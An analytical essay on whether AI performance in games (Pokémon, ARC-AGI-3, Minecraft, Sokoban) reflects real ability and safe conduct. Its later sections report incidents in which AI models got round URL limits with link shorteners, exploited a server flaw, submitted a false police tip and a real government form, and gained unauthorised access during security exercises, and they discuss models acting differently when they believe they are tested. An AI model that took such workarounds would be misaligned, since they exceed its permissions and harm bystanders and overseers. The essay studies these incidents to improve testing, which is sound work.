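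Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 decisions, for $65.40. This supports Anthropic's claim that the model needs little help, but only for the first of eight badges. Hu considers the rest a matter of budget. That seems optimistic, since Claude Opus 4.6 got through most of Pokémon Red and then spent months in the last cave.

The game was probably frozen most of the time, so the conditions may also have been easier than Hu thought. Hu says the game kept running while the model was thinking. But according to the model's prompt, the game advances only when the model acts, and the game's clock moved forward about 19 minutes in a session of nearly seven hours.

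Hu then read the model's reasoning. At turn 78, just after choosing its first creature, Claude wrote in its notes that its rival would pick Charmander and challenge it to a battle, and that it would later collect "Oak's Parcel" from the shop in Viridian City and take it back to Professor Oak. Claude didn't receive the parcel until turn 219. Much later, it recognised a minor opponent by his opening line about shorts and tried to remember which creatures he had.

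The parcel's name was not in the prompt and had not yet appeared on the screen, so it must have come from training. This holds even if the model's written reasoning doesn't show how it really chose its moves.

The prompt had also included an instruction, in capital letters, not to rely on memory of Pokémon games. Claude mostly treated what it remembered as a prediction and waited for the screen to confirm it. A stricter ban would be hard to write, because a model that ignored everything it knew couldn't recognise a health bar. In the Sapphire run, according to Hu, Claude again wrote down events before they happened, but it called the game "Ruby" throughout its notes.

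### Knowing the route and walking it

The parcel shows that Claude remembered the plot, but not how much of its success came from remembering. Claude knew that the first gym was in Pewter City, but after catching its first wild creature, it needed more than 1,000 decisions to get there. Along the way it bumped into a ledge, searched for a gap, and noted that ledges can only be crossed downward. It also had to win its battles and decide when to stop fighting and heal.

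Earlier Claude models were presumably trained on many of the same walkthroughs, but they played much worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had basic knowledge of the game and still got lost early on. Prior knowledge therefore can't be the whole reason Fable 5 did better, although Fable 5 may have more detailed knowledge of the game. Hu has suggested quizzing several models on obscure FireRed facts, which would be an easy way to check whether it does.

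Karten and colleagues make a similar argument about the PokéAgent competition. Training data covers move types, damage formulas and creature rankings. But they argue that using this knowledge over many turns, with part of the situation hidden, is fundamentally different from the recall tasks where familiar test material usually inflates scores.

The argument is strong for battles between two players. The opponent's team is hidden, chance affects the outcome, and human players keep inventing new strategies, so old advice stops working. The argument is weaker for the story, where the map and the order of tasks never change and a memorised walkthrough stays correct.

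Minecraft is in between, because its recipes stay the same but every new world has a different map. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini 4 Argon already knew a lot about Minecraft, yet its agents overlooked the dragon's healing crystals for most of their run.

Prior knowledge can also mislead a model. *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone* describes another model in Hu's harness. Kimi K3 delivered the parcel, then left the delivery out when it rewrote its notes. It planned to fetch the parcel again and spent a few hundred actions trying before it inferred from its team of creatures that it must be further along in the game. Its memory of the plot probably made the wrong plan look reasonable.

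### The same model in a changed game

Researchers can measure how much recall contributes by giving the same model a similar game that it doesn't know. Hu first tried Pokémon Crystal, where Claude failed to cross one early route in 763 turns, even though it started over several times. Hu attributes the failure to Claude's less precise memory of Crystal's world. That may be right, but Crystal is also a famous game with plenty of walkthroughs, and much of the evidence for the weaker memory is the failure itself.

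*The Brave Wanderer* describes a better test. Hu gave Claude a January 2026 fan-made modification of FireRed in which the player joins the villains, Team Rocket. Hu kept the same harness and limit of 2,000 decisions.

| | FireRed | Team Rocket version |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent human play time | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Share of the main story | about 10% | about 1% |
| Times Claude wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
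| Tokens written per turn | 257 | 461 |
| Total cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |

The drop from 10% to 1% exaggerates the difference, because the modified game is two to three times as long. Measured in human play time, Claude got about a third as far. It took notes about as often as before but couldn't keep track of where places were. At one point it walked past a Pokémon Center, where creatures heal. Nearly five hours later a quest required it to go there, and it still hadn't found its way back when the run ended.

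Hu doesn't consider this a clean experiment, since the new game opens with a maze that is much harder than FireRed's first town. Claude still knew how Pokémon works in general and remembered that the original version of the maze had doors with passwords. There was only one run of each game. Knowing the plot and the map probably helped Claude a lot, but the threefold gap is a very rough estimate of how much.

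Hu next plans to rearrange the map of the official game and leave everything else unchanged. This would remove most of the difference in difficulty, but a model that has memorized the old map may do worse than one trained on nothing about Pokémon. The test would therefore measure how well a model discards outdated information as well as how well it learns a new map.

A simpler approach is to keep the test games secret, as VideoGameBench does with some of its games. This makes it harder for developers to tune a model for them. But those games are old, so a model's training data may include text about them anyway. Outsiders also can't check results on secret games.

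A newly made game has no walkthrough, but somebody has to build it and test it on people. It can also lose its novelty. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes puzzles for testing AI, kept the official test sets for its first two benchmarks private. According to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number code for colours even though the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The foundation believes that developers trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not they meant to beat the benchmark. Keeping a test private can't prevent this if the public examples are too similar to it.

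### New versions of popular games

*AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, February 2026) describes a way to make new games quickly. The researchers started with popular titles from Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a simplified version of each, software tested it for bugs, and a person played it and asked for changes. Each game took about 30 minutes to make. The project produced 100 games, 90 of which stay private.

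The researchers recruited 106 people online, who each played ten of the games for two minutes per game. Seven models played too, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software paused the game every second so the models could choose their next actions. The best model averaged 8.5 on a scale where 100 was the median human score in each game.

That average is a *geometric mean*, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so low scores pull it down sharply. The researchers counted any score below 1 as 1. A model that scored 30 in 65 games and 1 in the other 35 would have a geometric mean of about 9 and an ordinary average of about 20. The real results were roughly similar, with models making almost no progress in 30% to 40% of the games and reaching 10% to 30% of the human level in most of the others.

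These games are only partly unfamiliar. The prompt described each game to the model, and people who compared clips rated the new versions as very similar to the originals. A model that knows the original may therefore recognise the new version. The models did badly despite this possible advantage, which makes the result stronger evidence of weakness in the models of that time.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two set-ups

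The ARC Prize Foundation went further with ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, by trying to avoid any resemblance to existing games. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and the option to click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. There are no letters, numbers or familiar symbols such as door keys, and green never means "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and teaches the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

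To check that two games differ enough, the designers look for a single program that solves both. If it is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar. The designers also have software press buttons at random for up to a million steps, to make sure it can't beat any level after the first.

Scores depend on how many actions the player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for one level:

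level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking doesn't count as an action. In March, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.37%, GPT-5.4 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 0.25%, while people had solved every game.

"People" here means the testers as a group. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48%, which is far above 1% but well below the 100% that headlines suggest.

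OpenAI also found that the harness accounted for part of the models' difficulty. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest moves when the history got too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

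The foundation now reports results for both set-ups. The standard one is the same for every company's models and lets them carry forward only the notes they write. The adapted one uses the memory features that the model's developer built. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on the adapted one. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%.

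The standard score is better for comparing companies, and the adapted score is closer to what users get. Neither set-up gives the model any information about the game, so both scores are good evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar one. With some other harnesses, the prior knowledge comes from the people who built them. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that its hand-built harness was designed for and 0% on a game that it wasn't designed for.

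In March, The Decoder reported that the human action count came from the second-best of ten first-time players, but ARC Prize compares GPT-6 Astra with the median player who finished each level. If the scoring rule changed too, high scores became easier to get. However, doubling the human count multiplies a level's score by four at most, so this can't explain a rise from under 1% to 62.7%. On the adapted set-up, Astra also used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels.

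Practice on similar games may have helped Astra, as the foundation thinks it helped earlier models with the older puzzles. Astra still had to find out what the objects in each private game did and what counted as winning.

### What it is worth to know the rules

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) also removed the pictures. Each of its 70 games, released in August, is a short string of characters that changes when the player presses a key. The player has to discover the rules and the goal. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Many games have a separate area for experiments, and extra steps within the limit don't lower the score. Experts wrote the games by hand, and 49 of the 70 are private.

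Claude Opus 5 did best, winning 50 of the 70 games. For each game, at least one person won on the first attempt, but many of these players came from universities and puzzle-solving communities, and the paper doesn't give a typical player's win rate. It's fairer to compare people as a group with the models as a group. Together, the eight models won 57 games, so people were still ahead. Most models played each game only once, so a rerun might change these numbers a little.

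The researchers also directly measured how much knowing a game's rules helps. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 games without help and 69 when the prompt explained the rules and the goal, but no strategy. With that explanation, it almost stopped using the area for experiments, since it had little left to find out.

This is the clearest evidence that prior knowledge can change what a game tests. Gemini only had to plan and carry out a solution when it was given the rules, but otherwise it had to work them out first, and it usually failed. A model trained on a FireRed walkthrough gets similar help, though it still has to read the screen and play for thousands of turns. We therefore can't use DiG-bench to estimate how large the effect is in Pokémon.

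Battleday and colleagues also turned five ARC-AGI-3 games into text. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people needed, although it had scored under 1% on the official benchmark. The sample is small, but it suggests that the early ARC-AGI-3 scores reflected trouble with the large grid and the harness as well as with learning new rules.

### Can AI beat a new video game?

In spring 2026, Julian Togelius and colleagues argued that AI still could not beat a new video game. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises their case. Systems that learn by trial and error become experts at one game and may fail if the colours change. Systems that plan ahead need a fast and accurate simulation, which most modern games can't provide. Language models learn from text instead of from sequences of game states and actions, and their famous wins often rely on software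 built for the game in question.

The claim that language models do poorly at unfamiliar games was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time. The best model averaged 8.5% of the human median on AI GameStore, and every frontier model scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. But the claim is now out of date, at least for short games. Togelius and colleagues also thought that language models lacked a way to build up knowledge over a long interaction. Astra did this in ARC-AGI-3 by writing notes in its own compact notation. The notes recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had found and its planned steps.

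Part of their argument still stands. They think an AI should learn a new game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. A person can finish an ARC-AGI-3 game in about 20 minutes at most. The only long unfamiliar game discussed here is the Team Rocket version of Pokémon, where Claude Fable 5 took almost nine hours to cover what takes a person less than an hour.

OpenAI cites a more encouraging case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ends. But this is one success, and the game is a sequel, so the model's training data may well have covered the original. A much better test would be to give GPT-6.2 Astra several long games released after its training cutoff, none of them sequels.

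### A cleaner test is harder to watch

A viewer can understand "it finished Pokémon" without any explanation. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence that a model can learn something new, but a replay shows coloured blocks moving around a grid, and viewers can't tell a good move from a bad one until they've worked out the rules. The foundation has put some of the games online for anyone to play, which helps, but learning a new game takes far more effort than watching a stream of a familiar one.

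AI GameStore's simplified versions are a possible compromise. Fans of the original can follow what is happening, and the details are new. But the similarities may also help a model that knows the original.

How much this prior knowledge matters also depends on what the test is for. A memorised walkthrough can ruin a test of how quickly a model learns. Knowing the way to Pewter City matters much less when researchers are testing whether the model reports its failures honestly, so a famous game may be adequate for that purpose.

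Hu's rearranged FireRed could be the most useful way to show the public a model's prior knowledge. People who know the game would immediately see the mistake if a model headed for Viridian City's old location. A presenter could show them the new map first, then let them see how long the model takes to adjust its route.

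## Whether results in games carry over to real use

Even a test on a rearranged version of Pokémon FireRed would only measure how well a model plays that version. Winning gym badges has little practical use, so a game result matters mostly for what it predicts about something else. *Transfer* is the extent to which performance or behaviour in a game carries over to other tasks or to real use.

People who say that results in games carry over to real use may mean that models with high game scores also do well on other tests, that training in a game improves a model's other skills, or that a model which behaves safely in a game will also do so elsewhere. Good evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

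### Do game scores predict other scores?

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) tests models on six games, including Tetris, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets) and Ace Attorney (a courtroom drama told mostly in text). To find out what the games measure, the researchers compared the results of eight models with the same models' results on 20 existing benchmarks. They used *Spearman's rank correlation*, which ignores the size of the scores and compares only the order of the models:

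ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and a value near 0 means no relation.

Sokoban results correlated strongly with maths and coding benchmarks, and Ace Attorney results with a language benchmark. Results in Tetris and 2048, a puzzle about merging numbered tiles, correlated most closely with benchmarks of pattern recognition. The researchers left out Super Mario Bros. because its scores varied too much from run to run.

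Eight models is a very small sample. If two tests rank the models identically except that the best model on one comes last on the other, the rank correlation ρ drops from 1 to 0.33. With eight models, ρ has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. Five games and 20 benchmarks make 100 pairs, so about five would pass by chance even if no game were related to any benchmark.

The researchers also tried to predict each game's ranking from the models' scores in language, physics, vision, maths and coding. The predictions correlated with the real rankings at 0.93 for Sokoban but only 0.25 for 2048. Even the 0.93 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula has six adjustable numbers and was fitted to only eight models.

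Karten and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion about Pokémon battles. They compared 16 models' battle scores with 49 benchmarks and found no correlation above 0.77. The average, ignoring sign, was 0.45. They also used an earlier analysis of 83 models, which found that two underlying patterns account for about 90% of the variation in ordinary benchmark scores. This means a model's results on a few of these tests roughly predict most of its results on the rest. The same two patterns account for only 27% of the variation in battle scores. They call Pokémon battling "nearly orthogonal" to standard benchmarks, meaning almost unrelated.

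Battling is probably moderately related to what other benchmarks measure, though they leave much of the variation in battling results unexplained. Calling it unrelated seems too strong. If it were, chance alone would produce an average correlation of about 0.2 with 16 models, assuming every model had a score on every benchmark. The actual average is more than twice that, and many researchers would call 0.77 a strong correlation.

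The two studies disagree less than their summaries suggest, and the rest of the disagreement may partly come from differences in the games and in how the results are summarised. A Sokoban player sees the whole board and has no opponent, much like someone solving a maths problem, while a Pokémon player faces an opponent whose team is partly hidden. *lmgame-Bench* highlights the benchmarks that match each game best, while Karten and colleagues emphasise how much of the battle scores the benchmarks do not explain.

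The harness can also affect whether game results appear to carry over. Without one, 40% of the runs in *lmgame-Bench* did no better than random play, and scores that are mostly luck can't correlate strongly with other abilities. With the harness, which gave models the board as text, 86.7% of runs beat random play. PokéAgent's battle harness, which can search through possible moves, narrows the gap between weak and strong models, so it may hide a link between their battle scores and their other abilities.

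Prior knowledge can also make game scores correlate with other test scores. In Ace Attorney, models whose output was closer to fan-published transcripts scored higher. This link disappeared when the researchers disguised the names and reworded the text. A model that does well on both Ace Attorney and a language test may therefore have been trained on more of the script without being better at reasoning about it.

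Neither study compared game scores with performance on real work. Scores that match existing benchmarks may add no new information, while scores that differ may reflect a useful skill or just noise. Recovering from mistakes is a plausible candidate for such a skill. Karten and colleagues report that in battles, weaker models often followed a small mistake with more mistakes and lost games they could still have won. A test made of separate questions can't show this. An agent could easily have the same problem on a long office task, but somebody would have to measure it there.

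### What a model learns from Sokoban

*lmgame-Bench* tested whether training on games transfers to other tasks by training two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with reinforcement learning. One copy was trained on Sokoban on a 6 × 6 board, and the other on a tiny version of Tetris with two simple shapes. The paper then evaluated both copies on other tests.

| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
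|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6 × 6 board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, one type of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld (rearranging blocks), in text | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, two-dimensional version | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop (buying items in a simulated shop) | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD (database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

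Practice in one game clearly helped with the other, and it also helped with the two-dimensional version of Blocksworld and with online shopping. Maths scores hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the training doesn't transfer to maths and coding, but the score on BIRD, a coding test, fell by nearly a third after Sokoban training, so game practice may have damaged an existing skill.

It's less clear what the model learned. If Sokoban had made it a better planner in general, its score on the text version of Blocksworld should have risen too. It may have learned to read positions on a grid instead, but that wouldn't explain the gain on WebShop. Some of the gain could come from practice at replying in the right form over many turns, because all the tests used the same prompt format as the training and WebShop also requires a series of actions. A useful control would be to train another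 copy for equally long on a multi-turn task that isn't a game.

In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) tested transfer between much larger games. SIMA 2, an agent built on a Gemini model, sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, without any hidden data from the game. It trained on seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim, and three research environments. Most of its training data came from recordings of people playing.

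The researchers kept two test games, ASKA and Minecraft, out of SIMA 2's training. ASKA is a Viking survival game from 2024. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 attempted 50 tasks, each in 15 configurations. For a fair human comparison, the researchers recruited people who knew video games but had never played either of these.

The SIMA Team reports that the agent generalised robustly to environments it hadn't seen. It could also act in photorealistic worlds that Genie 3, another Google model, generated in real time. This is good evidence that skills can carry over from one game to another, which early game-playing agents mostly failed to do. But the new games weren't entirely unfamiliar. ASKA involves gathering, crafting, building and fighting, as do several of the training games, including Valheim, which is also about Viking survival. The agent hadn't trained on Minecraft, but the Gemini model underneath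 had already learned a lot about it.

The developers also mixed non-game data into the training, which they found crucial for preserving Gemini's existing vision, dialogue and reasoning abilities. The drop on BIRD suggests that a model can lose existing abilities without such a mixture, although the models and training methods are too different for a direct comparison.

SIMA 2's developers hope that its skills will eventually transfer to robots. Moufarek and Bolton write that what agents learn in games "may one day transfer" to real problems. They cite one large success, AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and builds on Google DeepMind's earlier work with games. But AlphaFold drew on the researchers' methods, rather than on anything AlphaGo had learned by playing Go.

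### From Grand Theft Auto to real streets

Researchers have measured transfer from games to the physical world most directly in computer vision for driving. They can train a system on images from a game, then test it on photographs of real streets that people have labeled with the right answers.

Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016), in *Playing for Data*, took about 25,000 images from Grand Theft Auto V, a game set in a realistic city, to train a system to label every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. Labelling one photograph this way can take a person an hour or more. The researchers recorded the data that the game sent to the graphics hardware, which let them label an object once and reuse the label in other images. They labelled the whole set in 49 hours.

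CamVid is a set of street scenes filmed in Cambridge, England. A system trained on the game images plus one third of CamVid's training photographs did better than one trained on all of those photographs and no game images. The game images therefore replaced two thirds of the expensive photographs, but the system still used the rest.

In *Driving in the Matrix*, Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues (2016) trained a system to find cars using only images from the same game. They used up to 200,000 images, labelled automatically, and tested the system on KITTI, a set of photographs taken from a car in Germany. When trained on 10,000 game images, it did worse than an identical system trained on about 3,000 real street photographs, but with 50,000 it did better. Each game image evidently helped much less than a photograph, but the researchers could produce far more of them.

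These studies are now ten years old, and their systems only processed images. None of the systems drove a car, and one that finds cars in a photograph may still brake too late. But both studies included a test outside the game with known answers, which most claims about games lack.

Simulation for self-driving now relies much more on recordings of real roads. Developers replay recorded drives with changes, and the SIMA Team cites work that uses real driving video to train *world models*, which predict what will happen next from what the system has seen and done. The approach in 2016 was roughly the reverse, in that developers started with a game and hoped it resembled real streets.

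### What games leave out

Researchers have no equivalent of CamVid for safe conduct, so they have to ask how a game differs from the places where agents work. Incidents that Anthropic disclosed on October 9, 2026 show why those differences matter.

In one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* that on July 18 the model filled in a form on a police site about unsolved murders. It wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched "the description" near a street named on the page. The page didn't describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

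The site marked Claude's false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder as spam, and the tip never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms in general. Andrzejewski's Minecraft prompt had a similar gap, since it limited coordinates but didn't cover commands that don't use them.

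Most of the other incidents were forms of what Anthropic calls *persistence*, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. Persistence often wins games, but four differences between games and real use help explain why it causes more trouble outside them.

Failure in a game has few consequences. The Minecraft team died 605 times and kept respawning, but an agent on a live website may get only one attempt. An unreleased research model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. The copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form, with no way to undo it.

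A harness can also give an agent information it wouldn't normally see. The Minecraft agents could use their code to detect blocks and creatures behind solid rock. On a website, an agent sees only what the designers put on the page. In another evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page. A game harness could have identified the final click for it.

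Games also limit what an agent can do. Jev chose from a menu in Pokémon, and even the Minecraft agents, which wrote their own programs, had no cheat commands. An agent's options on the internet are much harder to list in advance. Anthropic had limited the length of web addresses in some of its tools, partly to block unwanted actions, and several Claude models got around the limit with free link-shortening services. Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a university's server and used it to complete some calculations after the public tool returned an error. A game can't test whether an agent would exploit a flawed server unless the designers include one.

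Finally, a game that is isolated from real systems has no outsiders to hurt. The Minecraft agents could harm only other programs, whereas the false tip concerned a real victim and the police had to deal with it. Other agents in the Minecraft team caught a false report within three minutes, while Anthropic found the false tip after 72 days and told the police nine days later.

Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic considered the impact minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Researchers could also add some of the missing features to a game by giving the agent only one life, hiding the state of the world, or including bystanders whose losses count against it. But the bystanders would still be simulated, and the model might detect that.

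A model's belief that it is being tested can affect its behaviour in either direction. In an earlier study by Anthropic, a model misbehaved less when it said it was being tested than when it said the situation was real. In September 2026, however, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises, after being wrongly told that they had no internet access. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they weren't. We therefore can't correct for this effect by assuming that models always behave better when they think they are being tested.

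### A safety test made from work tools

One alternative is to test agents with the software they would use in a job. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni et al., 2025) contains 356 tasks in which an agent has a web browser, files, a command line and a way to message colleagues. The tasks run in a sandbox with local copies of real services for sharing files and managing code. Other language models play the colleagues, some of whom try to persuade the agent to do something harmful.

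More realistic tests include several things that games leave out. In these tests, an agent may publish employees' personal details or delete a file that somebody needs. An unsafe shortcut is often available even when the user's request is harmless. The agent's possible actions are also much more open-ended than a menu of moves.

A script checks the final state of the files and websites for damage, and a second language model checks the transcript for unsafe attempts that failed. By the second model's ratings, the seven models tested behaved unsafely in 49% to 73% of the tasks where they reached the risky part. The tested models date from 2025, so these rates may be out of date, but there is still a problem with how unsafe behavior is counted.

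Between 35% and 49% of tasks ended before the agent reached any danger, often because it couldn't use a website properly. An agent that fails to download a confidential file can't leak it, and a script that checks only for damage will record the run as safe. The table shows how much this matters for two of the models. The last column multiplies the unsafe rate by the share of tasks that reached the risk to estimate the rate over all tasks.

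| Model | Tasks that never reached the risk | Unsafe when it did | Unsafe over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34.8% | 52.6% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 62.8% | 32% |

DeepSeek-R1 looks slightly safer over all tasks, but it was unsafe considerably more often once it reached the risk. A more capable version of the model might do more damage simply because it would reach the risk more often. Harm scores in text adventures have the same problem.

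Both grading methods also missed some unsafe behavior. The language model that read the transcripts rated 6% to 15% of tasks safe even though the script had found real damage, such as a leaked document. The script missed unsafe attempts that caused no damage.

OpenAgentSafety is closer to real use than Minecraft is, but it is still a simulation with no outsiders in it. A workplace setting also does not guarantee consistent results. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks and measured how well the rankings agreed, using *Kendall's W*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The result was 0.10, which for four rankings means an average correlation of about −0.2 between pairs. On average, a model's safety rank on one benchmark did not help predict its rank on another.

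The four benchmarks cover different risks, so a model's results on them may differ. For example, a model may be good at refusing requests for harmful work but bad at spotting malicious instructions hidden in a document. A single game is therefore unlikely to predict "safety" in general, and could at best predict one kind of conduct.

### Why a failure counts for more than a clean run

A failure in a game is useful evidence even without a theory of how game results transfer to real use. If a model breaks a clear rule in Minecraft, this shows that the model, with that harness, can break a clear rule. A developer can then check agents that do other work for the same failure, such as the Minecraft agent's premature announcement of success.

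An agent's breaking a rule in a game is stronger evidence of how it will behave in real use if the rule also applies outside the game. A false report to the researchers is therefore stronger evidence than an impostor's lie in Among Us, where the rules call for deception.

A clean run proves much less, even before anyone asks about transfer. Suppose an agent fails in some fixed share of runs, and researchers see no failure in *n* independent runs. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with this, at the usual 95% level, is:

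1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

After one clean run, the true failure rate could be as high as 95%. After ten, that limit falls to 26%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 clean runs. The Minecraft team's thousands of decisions share one world, one set of notes and one set of instructions, so they count as one run, not thousands of independent tests.

Even 300 clean runs would cover only the situations in that game. Anthropic had tested its models extensively before release, but the tests did not indicate that the models could misbehave as severely as they did in the security incidents. Anthropic had never run an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The company says that building tests that represent how a model behaves in deployment is an open research problem.

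### Matching a game to a job

Testing the same models on matched tasks, one in a game and one at work, would be the most direct way to find out whether conduct transfers. Each pair of tasks should test a single kind of conduct, such as admitting failure. In a Minecraft version, an agent might have to deliver twelve units of blaze powder when a bug makes the last one impossible to collect. In an office version, it would have to process twelve invoices, one of them in a damaged file. Both agents would get the same instructions about honesty and the same reward for a completed job, and a program would record whether each one reported the unfinished item.

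If the models that hide the failure in Minecraft also hide it in the office, the game has some predictive value. A convincing study would need more than the eight models in *lmgame-Bench*, and many runs of each model on each task. With 16 models, a correlation of about 0.5 would be statistically significant at the 5% level. The study should count only the runs in which the agent reached the impossible item, for the reason OpenAgentSafety gives.

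Researchers would also need a second office task that tests the same conduct. If the two office tasks agree only at 0.5, it would be unfair to expect closer agreement between Minecraft and either one. Researchers should check that general ability doesn't explain the result, because a more capable model might notice the damaged file and the bug more often without being more honest.

Anthropic did something similar after the security incidents, running eight models in a simulated version of them. Claude Mythos 5, whose real incident worried the company most, took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, far more than any other model. So a simulation that closely copied the real situation identified the most worrying model, but it was less good at ranking the rest. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company, took a severely harmful action in 22% of runs, compared with 33% for Claude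 Mythos 5.1, which wasn't involved in any of the four incidents. The automated tester also tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these percentages can't be read as real-world rates.

The designers of this replica already knew which failure to look for. A fairer test would be to publish a game's ranking of the models first, then compare it with how they behave at work. Researchers could also follow the method of the Sokoban experiment by training a model to admit failure in Minecraft and counting its false reports in office work before and after the training.
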